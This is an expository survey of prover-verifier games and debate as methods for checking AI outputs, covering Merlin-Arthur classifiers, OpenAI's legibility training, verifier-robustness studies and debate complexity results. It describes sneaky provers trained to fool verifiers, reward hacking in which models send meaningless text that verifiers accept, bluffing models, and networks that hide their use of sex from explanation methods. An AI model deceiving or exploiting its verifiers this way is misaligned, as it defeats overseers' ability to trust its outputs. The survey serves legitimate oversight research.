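Without Morgana, Arthur and Merlin could develop a private code. Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands all contain both sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch reveals anything about the picture's class. Morgana breaks the code by sending sky from a boat picture. Arthur then learns to answer "don't know" to either patch, and Merlin has to send a feature found only in boat pictures or only in island pictures.

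### The bound and its five quantities

The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's features. Merlin chooses a feature from a randomly drawn input, and a second input is then drawn at random from all those that contain that feature. Precision is the probability that the two inputs belong to the same class. With two equally common classes, a precision of 0.5 means that the features give no information about the class, and a precision of 1 means that they determine it.

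Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower bound for two classes. If e = κε_s/α, then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − e/(1 − ε_c + e/B).

- **ε_c**, the completeness error, is the share of inputs that Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's features, in whichever class is worse.
- **ε_s**, the soundness error, is the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class, again in the worse class.
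- **B** is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one.
- **α**, the relative success rate, compares Morgana with Merlin on inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully for some class. It is Morgana's rate of convincing Arthur of that class when it is wrong, divided by Merlin's rate when it is right.
- **κ**, the asymmetric feature correlation, measures how far a set of features can be crowded into a few inputs of one class while being spread over many inputs of the other.

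The first three can be measured on test data. An invented dataset from the paper shows why κ matters. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show one fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur guesses the class from what he receives. This fails only for the two pictures with six objects, so ε_c and ε_s are both 1/7. But each fish appears once in each class, so the precision is only 0.5. Here κ is 6, and the formula gives a valid lower bound of 0.36. With κ set to 1, it would give 0.71, which is higher than the actual precision.

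No one knows how to calculate κ for most real datasets. It can't exceed the number of possible features in one input, but that limit is too high to be useful. For square patches of a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the limit is roughly 784. Using that value for κ, with ε_c at 5 percent, ε_s at 2 percent and balanced classes, the bound falls almost to zero.

### When the test adversary is too weak

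A low measured ε_s may mean that Arthur is hard to fool, or that Morgana is bad at fooling him. The bound accounts for this by dividing ε_s by α. The table below applies the formula with ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.02, κ = 1 and equal classes. The last column converts precision into bits of information about the class, where one bit would fully determine it.

| Relative success rate α | ε_s/α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
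|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.56 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.07 bits |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.44 | None |

In every row, Morgana fools Arthur 2 percent of the time in testing. At α = 0.1, up to 21 percent of the inputs in one class could contain a feature that Merlin uses for the other, and a stronger adversary could find those features and fool Arthur with them. It might also find misleading features that Merlin never uses. The theorem doesn't limit how often those succeed, because it bounds only how informative Merlin's features are and doesn't guarantee soundness against every later prover.

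In the worst case, α is close to zero. Wäldchen and colleagues construct images in which Merlin's feature for one class is a small set of pixels whose values add up to a fixed number. Images of the other class contain the same pixels hidden among many others. Morgana would have to solve the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, to find them. Arthur classifies every image correctly and a practical Morgana almost never fools him, yet the features for the first class carry no information about that class.

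They suggest that an auditor could test a company's hiring classifier with a Morgana of its own. This works only if the auditor's Morgana has as much computing power as the company's Merlin. For small datasets, the auditor can avoid this requirement with an exhaustive search. A census record with 14 entries has only 3,432 possible sets of seven, so the search would find any that fool Arthur.

### Experiments with census records and digits

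In one experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues tried to train a classifier that accepted only men while hiding that it used sex to decide. Merlin could show Arthur one entry from each census record, and they penalized Merlin for showing "sex". When they ignored soundness, Merlin signalled men by showing education and women by showing working hours. When they required soundness of at least 90 percent, Merlin went back to showing "sex" despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped Merlin from showing "sex", but accuracy fell to 45 percent.

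For comparison, they trained ordinary networks to hide their use of sex as an input from six common explanation methods. This worked against all six, and the networks' accuracy stayed above 98 percent.

The census result depended on removing two entries, marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. When these were restored, Merlin mostly showed the relationship entry, and accuracy was 71 percent even with the larger penalty and the soundness requirement. This fits the theorem, because relationship is informative about sex, but the theorem doesn't settle whether a company may use that information.

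They then tested the bound on handwritten digits, separating 2 from 4 and 6 from 9. Here they could estimate precision directly by finding other images with the same pixels. One feature from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The bound, which assumed moderate κ and α, stayed below the measured precision throughout. It was close for large features but much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes.

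These results support the assumption for simple images. On more complex data, a feature large enough to identify the class will rarely appear twice, so researchers can't check the bound this way.

### Larger images and harder questions

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2025) applies the method to larger images by replacing pixels with concepts. A separate pretrained model scores each image against a vocabulary of concepts, and the provers choose 32 of these scores to show Arthur. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, Arthur identified 67.0 percent of images from Merlin's concepts and 35.1 percent from pixels. Measured soundness was above 99 percent for both. The pixel version could score that high despite its low accuracy because an answer of "don't know" counts as a success against Morgana.

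Each soundness figure is an average over test images and ten training runs, and covers only the Morgana trained alongside Arthur in each run. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and treat the bound as motivation for their method instead of calculating it.

A verifier's error rates may also change with the questions it faces. *Trust but Verify* reports that the gap in accuracy between the answers its language-model verifier accepted and those it rejected collapsed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The paper attributes this to the verifier's lack of knowledge in those fields, which error rates measured on easier questions would not have revealed.

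## Legibility training with verifiers of different sizes

A language model can get a problem right and still write a solution that is hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People checking such solutions under a time limit made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less optimized model.

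Legibility is how easily a human or a weaker model can tell whether a solution is correct. To preserve it, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover against a much smaller language model that was learning to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They repeated the training with verifiers whose compute ranged from a ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

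The verifier takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a score v between 0 and 1. A single prover model plays two roles, and the prompt specifies which one. In both roles, the prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

In the 2021 game, the prover had to argue for "yes" whether or not the claim was true. Here the prover chooses which answer to argue for, so it can make a false claim about any problem. A program marks a solution correct if its final answer matches the known right answer, so training never teaches the verifier to reject a bad argument that ends in the right answer.

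Completeness now requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and get a score of 1 from the verifier. Soundness requires that no prover from the same model family get a score above 0 for an incorrect solution. Kirchner and colleagues limit soundness to that family because they want to know whether a verifier can trust models of a certain size, architecture and training.

The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the score v and on whether the solution fits the role (q = 1) or not (q = 0). The reward must satisfy two conditions.

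- **Role before score:** any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that doesn't, so r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores.
- **Higher scores earn more:** among solutions that fit the role, r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

For example, the designer could set the reward to v for a solution that fits the role and −1 for one that doesn't. The verifier's loss is an average over the two roles, and it is zero only if the verifier gives 1 to every correct solution it receives and 0 to every incorrect one.

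### The unstated premise of Theorem 1

Kirchner and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that the verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria of this game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. It assumes that the prover can use any rule that maps problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

As in the 2021 theorem, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium because no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The sneaky prover earns only r(0, 1), but it can't do better, since every incorrect solution scores 0 and a correct one wouldn't fit its role.

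The converse starts from an equilibrium.

1. The verifier's loss is zero.
2. If the helpful prover answered some problem incorrectly, it would earn more by switching to a correct solution, so it answers every problem correctly.
3. Completeness and soundness then follow as in the 2021 proof, because any failure of either would give the verifier a positive loss. (For completeness, the published proof considers only a correct solution that scores exactly 0, but the argument works for any score below 1.)

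Step 1 is the unstated premise. The proof introduces it with "We already know", but nothing earlier in the paper establishes it. It holds if the verifier can use any function, because one such function assigns 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every incorrect one. The theorem specifies which rules the prover can use but places no condition on the verifier class. Theorem 2 of Anil and colleagues needs the same step, but their definition of the problem includes realizability.

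The proof would also work with a less capable verifier. For each problem, the verifier only has to accept one correct solution and reject all the incorrect ones. The helpful prover will then send the solution that the verifier accepts, because the prover's reward rises with the verifier's score. This strict preference avoids the tie that complicated the 2021 theorem.

Suppose every correct solution has a flawed lookalike that the verifier cannot tell apart from it. Under the log loss, the equilibrium is then like that of the erasure channel with a verifier that confuses two messages. The verifier scores both solutions 1/2, so the flawed ones are as convincing as the correct ones.

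Other theoretical work states the premise explicitly. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies how many examples are needed to learn a good verifier from a given class. One of its methods picks any verifier that makes no mistakes on the training examples, and the assumption of realizability guarantees that the class contains such a verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not exactly match the theorem's assumptions. Language models produce random outputs, and they can represent only some of the possible mappings from problems to solutions. Training neural networks is also not guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently. The researchers therefore look for an approximate, local equilibrium and for verifiers that resist a limited set of attacks.

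### How the training rounds work

The training data combined a standard set of grade-school problems with 100,000 synthetic ones. It was split in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Each round has two phases.

The verifier trains first. It learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones by comparing pairs of solutions to the same problem. The solutions come from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones from each.

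The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against the frozen verifier, with a helpful or sneaky role randomly assigned for each problem. In the early rounds, the sneaky prover eventually finds incorrect solutions that score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the researchers end the round there. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so the same trick is unlikely to work again. Both models restart from their initial weights in the next round, and only the verifier's training data changes.

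The end of an early round resembles the equilibrium with flawed lookalikes because the verifier scores correct and incorrect solutions equally. Training makes progress if the sneaky prover takes longer to reach that point in each new round.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how the flaws changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader has to compare them with the problem to find the mistake. Kirchner and colleagues found the same trend when GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions. In later rounds, the worst portion of each solution still scored very low, but the average score across portions rose,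 so the errors had become more localized.

The reward that worked best in practice breaks the theorem's first condition. The researchers compared each solution's score with the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution above the average earned the difference if it fitted the role and lost that amount if it didn't, while any solution below the average received −1. A helpful prover could therefore receive −0.1 for a wrong solution that scored slightly above average and −1 for a correct one that scored below it.

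Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward much closer to the theorem's, in which the prover received the verifier's score for solutions that fitted its role and −2 for the rest. The sneaky prover then did not consistently take longer to succeed in later rounds. They suspect that solutions from the two roles quickly came to differ in style, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of checking the maths. In support, they found that a very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones throughout training. With the more successful reward, it could do so by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. They caution that they may not have tuned the less successful version well.

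### How large the verifier has to be

Kirchner and colleagues measured a verifier's size by the computing power used to pretrain it, as a fraction of the prover's. They kept the prover the same and varied the verifier.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 10^−4 (one ten-thousandth) | Training is unstable, and the provers are weak and hard to follow |
| 10^−3 to 10^−1.8 (one thousandth to about one sixty-third) | The helpful prover improves, and the sneaky prover struggles more in later rounds |
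| 10^0 (equal) | The verifier does not become more robust over the rounds, and the provers are accurate but hard to follow |

With the smallest verifier, the solutions degenerated. Given the problem about Shawna's father, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define useful concepts and notations. It then changed the ages to dollar amounts and gave the answer as 385.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier with too little capability may be fundamentally unable to check the solutions, in which case realizability fails. When the verifier matches the prover in size, they suggest that the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes because the two models are so similar. Lack of capacity probably does not explain this second case, since a larger model should be able to carry out most of the checks that a smaller one can. More likely, training did not find a good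 verifier, even if the class contained one.

These limits are uncertain. The researchers tuned the share of training data from each earlier round for only one verifier size, 10^−3, and used the same setting for the others. They say they cannot rule out that the very small and very large verifiers failed because of poorly chosen settings. The sweep also used a single prover, so it doesn't show whether what matters is the ratio or the verifier's absolute ability. The 10^−4 verifier may have been too weak at arithmetic. If so, a verifier with the same ratio to a much larger prover might work.

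To test soundness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers against frozen verifiers from five rounds. Some provers played only the sneaky role, and others earned reward only for high scores. Larger verifiers were harder to exploit. No sneaky-only attack succeeded against the 10^−2 verifier after round 0 within 8,000 training steps, while two of the three kinds of attack worked against the 10^−3 verifier until round 4.

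An attack by a sneaky-only prover counted as successful if 95 percent of its solutions were wrong and their average score matched that of the helpful prover's correct solutions. An attacker that fooled the verifier on only a tenth of the problems would have failed. The results therefore measure how much training it takes to defeat a verifier on most problems, which is a weaker test than soundness. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete and recommend adding others, including ones that use the verifier's internal workings.

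### Rewarding only what convinces the verifier

The researchers also ran the game without roles, rewarding the prover with the verifier's score whether or not its answer was right. This reward doesn't satisfy the theorem's first condition because it no longer depends directly on correctness. The game would still produce correct solutions if the verifier were complete and sound, since the prover could then get a high score only by being right.

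In the experiment, the provers' accuracy first improved, but as training continued they produced incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. This is a common form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The researchers stopped each round once accuracy fell below 20 percent.

Adding the wrong solutions to the verifier's training data generally delayed the collapse in later rounds. Up to a size of 10^−2, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. But verifiers that became robust to this kind of prover were not always more robust to sneaky provers. Kirchner and colleagues also found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions, though that comparison comes from a flawed pilot study.

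### Can people check the solutions?

A small verifier is useful as a stand-in for people only if the solutions it can check are also easier for people to check. In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the initial model, the model trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

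Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, the prover solved substantially more problems than the initial model, and its solutions were just as legible. Training against a small verifier therefore also helped people check solutions, at least on simple problems with fairly standard solutions.

The main study did not include solutions from the sneaky prover. The incorrect solutions people saw were the helpful prover's mistakes, not attempts to deceive, so the study measures how well people can check a cooperative prover.

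Evidence about deception comes from the earlier pilot, in which ten people had one minute for each solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was comparatively high, but it fell in later rounds. The researchers had shown them the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the decline is real, training made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people and the small verifier better at resisting deception. Unlike the people, the verifier had trained on thousands of false solutions from earlier rounds.

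### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the method kept half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 percent and the correctness-only model's at 80 percent.

Legibility training may not have to reduce accuracy this much. Kirchner and colleagues required one text to serve as both the model's working and its explanation, which may have limited the model's ability to solve problems. They suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its working into a legible proof. The comparison may also be unfair to the correctness-only model, because an earlier version would have been less accurate but easier to read.

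Later studies suggest that the tax varies with the task and with the definition of legibility. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 reasoning tasks. They removed the final answer from the reasoning and asked another model to infer it, with and without the original question. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if that model gave the same answer both times. Rewarding only correct answers made the reasoning less sufficient on 17 of the 40 tasks. Adding rewards for sufficiency and for reasoning that affected the answer improved both without reducing accuracy.

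This result doesn't show that a small verifier can remove the tax. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for a prover with 3 billion parameters, and they recommend a very strong model for that role. They also didn't include a sneaky prover. Reasoning can count as sufficient under their measure even if it leaves out necessary steps, and the measure doesn't test whether a false argument would be just as persuasive.

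In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 12 existing models without training them. They gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the weaker models could then finish the problem. More accurate models tended to help less, but the correlation was only −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ranked first for accuracy and 11th for helpfulness, while Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

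### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee built the two-model arrangement that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first train a solver for correctness alone and freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution as a proof for the verifier, and must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, a property they call faithfulness. A sneaky translator tries to write convincing proofs of incorrect answers.

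Completeness requires the verifier to accept the translator's proof whenever the solver's answer is correct, so the model no longer has to be right about every problem. Kim and Lee argue that this definition is more natural, because a model can fail to solve some problems and still give checkable proofs for the others.

They prove that equilibria correspond to faithful translators and to complete and sound verifiers. The proof relies on the strong assumption, described earlier, that the available verifiers include a perfect classifier.

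The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and a 7-billion-parameter model as both solver and translator. Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8 percent of test problems, so the combined accuracy had to be close to the solver's, and the design removes the loss of accuracy almost automatically. There is little evidence on whether it produces legible proofs. The sneaky translator needed longer to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee did not test the proofs on people. In a preliminary experiment with a smaller verifier of 0.5 billion parameters, they found limited qualitative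 improvements in legibility.

One of their sample proofs shows how a verifier can reward brevity that leaves out a needed step. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's proof states that the library lent 42 books yesterday, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for today, and then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's proof from the same round contains the same two steps but gives the answer 126. The two proofs differ mainly in their last number, so a reader has to do the addition to tell which is right. The faithful translator's first version was wordier but included the addition.

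The 22.3 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how much accuracy the older method loses. It implies that the method kept about 27 percent of the solver's gain over the base model, whereas OpenAI reported half. Kim and Lee's models, training algorithm and verifier loss were different from OpenAI's, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They also note that their version did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

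### Small verifiers in later training experiments

A verifier's size only roughly predicts whether it will withstand training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. A program compared each answer with the known one, and a small language model rechecked any that didn't match. This is easier than checking a proof because the verifier is given the right answer.

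Fine-tuning a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters raised its precision on a fixed test set from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but the verifier failed when used in training. After about 450 steps, the rewards surged while the answers got worse, as judged by GPT-4o. The model had learned to send meaningless text that the verifier accepted. The original verifier was less accurate on the test set, but the model did not exploit it during training.

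Another verifier, with 3 billion parameters, withstood training. It gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, which Huang and colleagues suggest leaves an attacker less to manipulate. In a separate test, a 0.5-billion-parameter version also resisted nearly all of the attacks, while a 72-billion-parameter maths model was fooled 12 percent of the time on average. Among the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, larger ones were generally harder to fool, but size alone did not protect them from attacks.

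The original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier also accepted meaningless text in the separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect it held up during training only because the model was too weak to find its flaws. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments with faulty verifiers, draws a similar distinction between errors that a model can reach during training and those it can't. In one experiment it describes, one systematic error reduced the share of problems solved from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. Another error occurred in only half the cases where it could have, and the model didn't exploit it because the advantage was too small.

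*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) isolates the effect of such errors by training 4-billion-parameter models against verifiers that each have one deliberate fault. An exact checker scores every output but doesn't affect the training. Training against one of the lenient verifiers reduced the true reward in every repeat, and the models exploited another even more.

Other researchers use the sneaky role mainly to train better critics. *SPC* (2025) trains one model to insert a faulty step into a correct solution and another to detect it. To confirm the fault, a third model finishes the solution several times from both the original step and the altered one. The altered step counts as faulty if every attempt from it fails and at least 75 percent of attempts from the original succeed. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) uses a similar contest and compares it with training modelled on Kirchner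 and colleagues' method. Both methods produced errors that were harder for other models to correct than errors from training without an opponent, and the paper's own contest produced the hardest. These results show that competition makes deception subtler, but not that the critic can keep up as the deceiver improves.

If a verifier can check only one kind of answer, the size of the rewards can determine whether the prover stays honest. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a model that must say whether a program is correct. The model can support the answer "buggy" with an input on which the program fails, and the verifier can test that input. Their verifier cannot confirm the answer "correct", so it gives a fixed reward b for that answer without checking. It gives a reward r for a bug report that passes the test.

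Suppose a program has a bug and the model's reports pass with probability p. If a valid report earns r and answering "correct" always earns b, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive training if pr is greater than b. One of the models started with p = 0.735, so with b = 1, r would have to be more than about 1.36.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on programs, logic puzzles and maths problems where the model could answer "I don't know". No run with pr/b above 1 ended in bluffing on nearly every item. Some runs slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at producing valid reports before bluffing took over. But raising the reward too far caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

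In one set of logic puzzles, the researchers also examined the internal activity of models that had learned to bluff. A simple classifier fitted before training could still recover the right answer from that activity, even though the models no longer gave it.

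## Debate before a judge with bounded computing time

Bottman and Oblomkov's verifier could test a report that a program has a bug, but it had to trust a report that the program was correct. A second prover with the opposite interest can help test such a report. If one prover claims that the program is correct, the other earns its reward by naming an input on which the program fails, and the verifier runs the program on that input. If a capable opponent cannot name such an input, the verifier has good reason to accept the claim, even though it cannot check it directly.

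*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a general game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge picks the winner. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether this is true in any given setting.

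The judge's rule is fixed before the debaters begin, so the judge is not a player in this game. One debater's win is the other's loss, so for a given question and a judge without randomness, every Nash equilibrium has the same winner. The babbling equilibrium of the 2021 game therefore cannot arise. This does not yet prove that the winner is the honest debater.

### From one message to a long debate

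Suppose the judge can carry out any polynomial-time check. With a single message from one prover, it can decide the problems in NP. If Alice makes a statement and Bob replies, Alice wins when she has a statement that no reply can defeat. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most researchers believe is much larger.

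Without randomness, a judge questioning a single prover can decide only problems in NP. A debate lets the judge decide more problems because Bob chooses his own replies, so Alice cannot write out the whole conversation in advance.

A small game shows how the proof works. Alice claims that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes this formula true:

(x or not y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

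Alice picks a value for x, Bob picks y, Alice picks z, and the judge checks the three brackets. Alice wins by making x true. The first bracket is then true whatever Bob picks, and the other two only require z to differ from y, which Alice can ensure because she picks last.

The general argument works backwards from the last move. A position is true if the rest of the claim is true with the values chosen so far filled in. In a true position, Alice has at least one move that keeps it true on her turn, and Bob has no move that makes it false on his. In a false position, Bob has at least one move that keeps it false, and Alice has no move that makes it true. Whoever is right at the start can therefore stay right through the last move, and the judge's check then confirms it.

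This proves the theorem because a polynomial-time program can rewrite any PSPACE problem as a claim of this form. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can find the winner of any such debate by exploring one line of play at a time, so debate before this judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one count must be wrong. If she gives the correct count of four below 8, she has to claim three from 8 to 15, and Bob picks that half. After three more halvings, she may be left claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can easily refute. A range of 300-digit numbers would take about 1,000 halvings. Azar and Micali's payments barely punish a miscount of one, but here Alice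 loses the debate because of it, provided Bob knows the correct counts.

### One misjudged position

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In a formula with 300 variables, finding a winning first move can require solving the rest of the formula. The judge needs much less power, but it must evaluate the final position correctly.

Adding a fourth bracket, (not x or not y), to the small formula makes the claim false. If Bob makes y true, the first bracket requires x to be true and the fourth requires x to be false.

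Suppose the judge overlooks the fourth bracket. It then misjudges only one of the eight possible final positions, where x and y are true and z is false. Alice makes x true. If Bob makes y false, she makes z true, which satisfies the formula. If Bob makes y true, she makes z false, and the judge wrongly accepts. Alice therefore wins with a false claim however well Bob plays.

The opposite error is just as damaging. If the judge wrongly rejects that same position in the original three-bracket game, Bob can always win against a true claim. In the four-bracket game, only four of the eight possible single errors reverse the result. The other four are harmless because they affect positions where y is false, which Bob can avoid by making y true.

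In a longer debate, even an extremely rare error by the judge can decide the outcome. Forty moves with two options each lead to more than a trillion final positions. For some formulas, misjudging just one of these positions reverses the result, because the debater who benefits will steer the debate towards it.

Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that, above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit debate. They do not know whether people are above that threshold. One worry is belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. The four-bracket game shows that the threshold cannot simply be a level of average accuracy.

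In theory, a judge's limited attention span is a less serious problem. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. This judge can still decide PSPACE problems if they can check each step locally, much as an amateur can referee Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score.

### A judge that sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the game on images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Both debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge saw only four or six pixels, which the debaters took turns choosing but could not change. The researchers had already trained the judge, a neural network, to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels.

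The debaters needed no training. They picked each pixel by searching 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge. This search approximates the best possible play.

In one version, the liar had to commit to one wrong digit before the first move. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of these lies succeeded. In the other version, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The debate figures below are averages over games in which the honest debater moved first and games in which the liar did.

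| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The commitment rule helped more than two extra pixels did. The gap between the four-pixel and six-pixel judges shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 3.7 with the rule, but grew to 14.7 without it. With a four-pixel judge, an honest debater who moved first against an uncommitted liar won only 51.0 percent of the time, barely better than random pixels.

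Dishonest debaters found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only nonzero pixels, so the judge's weakness came partly from the kind of evidence it could receive. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't permit it.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having an opponent, since a single honest helper would presumably also choose better pixels than random selection would. The debaters also couldn't present false evidence, as they could if they argued in words before a language-model judge.

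### Debaters with limited computing time

If the honest debater also has limited time, a dishonest one may be able to write an argument whose flaw the honest one cannot find. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore requires that an honest debater be able to win using only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time, and that the judge work much faster than either debater.

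These models of debate represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. With an oracle, a second prover can help in a way that a verifier's coin tosses cannot. Both the PCP theorem and the theorem that interactive proofs cover PSPACE fail for computations that consult an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* explains that if the result depends on every one of many oracle answers being right, a verifier with a single prover would have to check them all.

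An opponent can save the judge that work:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including the answers she predicts a person would give.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads only what that step depends on and checks it, asking a person if the step is a matter of judgement.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself. If all her steps are right, she passes the check whichever step Bob picks. The judge needs only one check because Bob identifies the step to examine, whereas the verifier in the ten-step game has to guess where the flaw is.

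The resulting theorem covers any computation of T steps whose questions to the oracle have length l. Up to constant factors, each debater needs T log T time and the judge needs l log T. The judge asks a constant number of questions, however large T is. The protocol relies on cross-examination, which lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript and lets participants question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. Without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate. The number of questions is still constant, but the judge's time also grows with the memory the computation uses.

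Alice can also propose a solution, such as a draft contract, and then defend a step-by-step check of it. In either case, people must in principle be able to verify the argument by reading a transcript of polynomial length. The debaters must also predict human answers accurately, since only the judge's questions go to real people. After training, nobody judges the debates, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

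### When the judge's answers are random

People do not always answer the same question the same way. Irving and colleagues had left debates about random processes as an open problem because a dishonest Alice could choose the "random" outcomes herself. Each outcome might look plausible even though the whole sequence was extremely unlikely.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, Alice states the probability of a "yes" at each step. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two, drop any whole part, and record a "yes" if the result is no greater than Alice's probability. Neither debater can control the outcome if the other's number is random. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge asks people that step's question many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's figure.

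How precise this comparison must be depends on how much small errors affect the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a computation K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every oracle answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final output by less than Kδ. Suppose a computation outputs "yes" only if 1,000 separate judgements all come out "yes". Lowering the probability of each "yes" judgement from 1 to 0.999 lowers the chance of a final "yes" from 1 to 0.37, and K is about 1,000. If the computation instead outputs one of the 1,000 judgements chosen at random, the same change lowers the chance of a final "yes" by only 0.001, and K is about 1.

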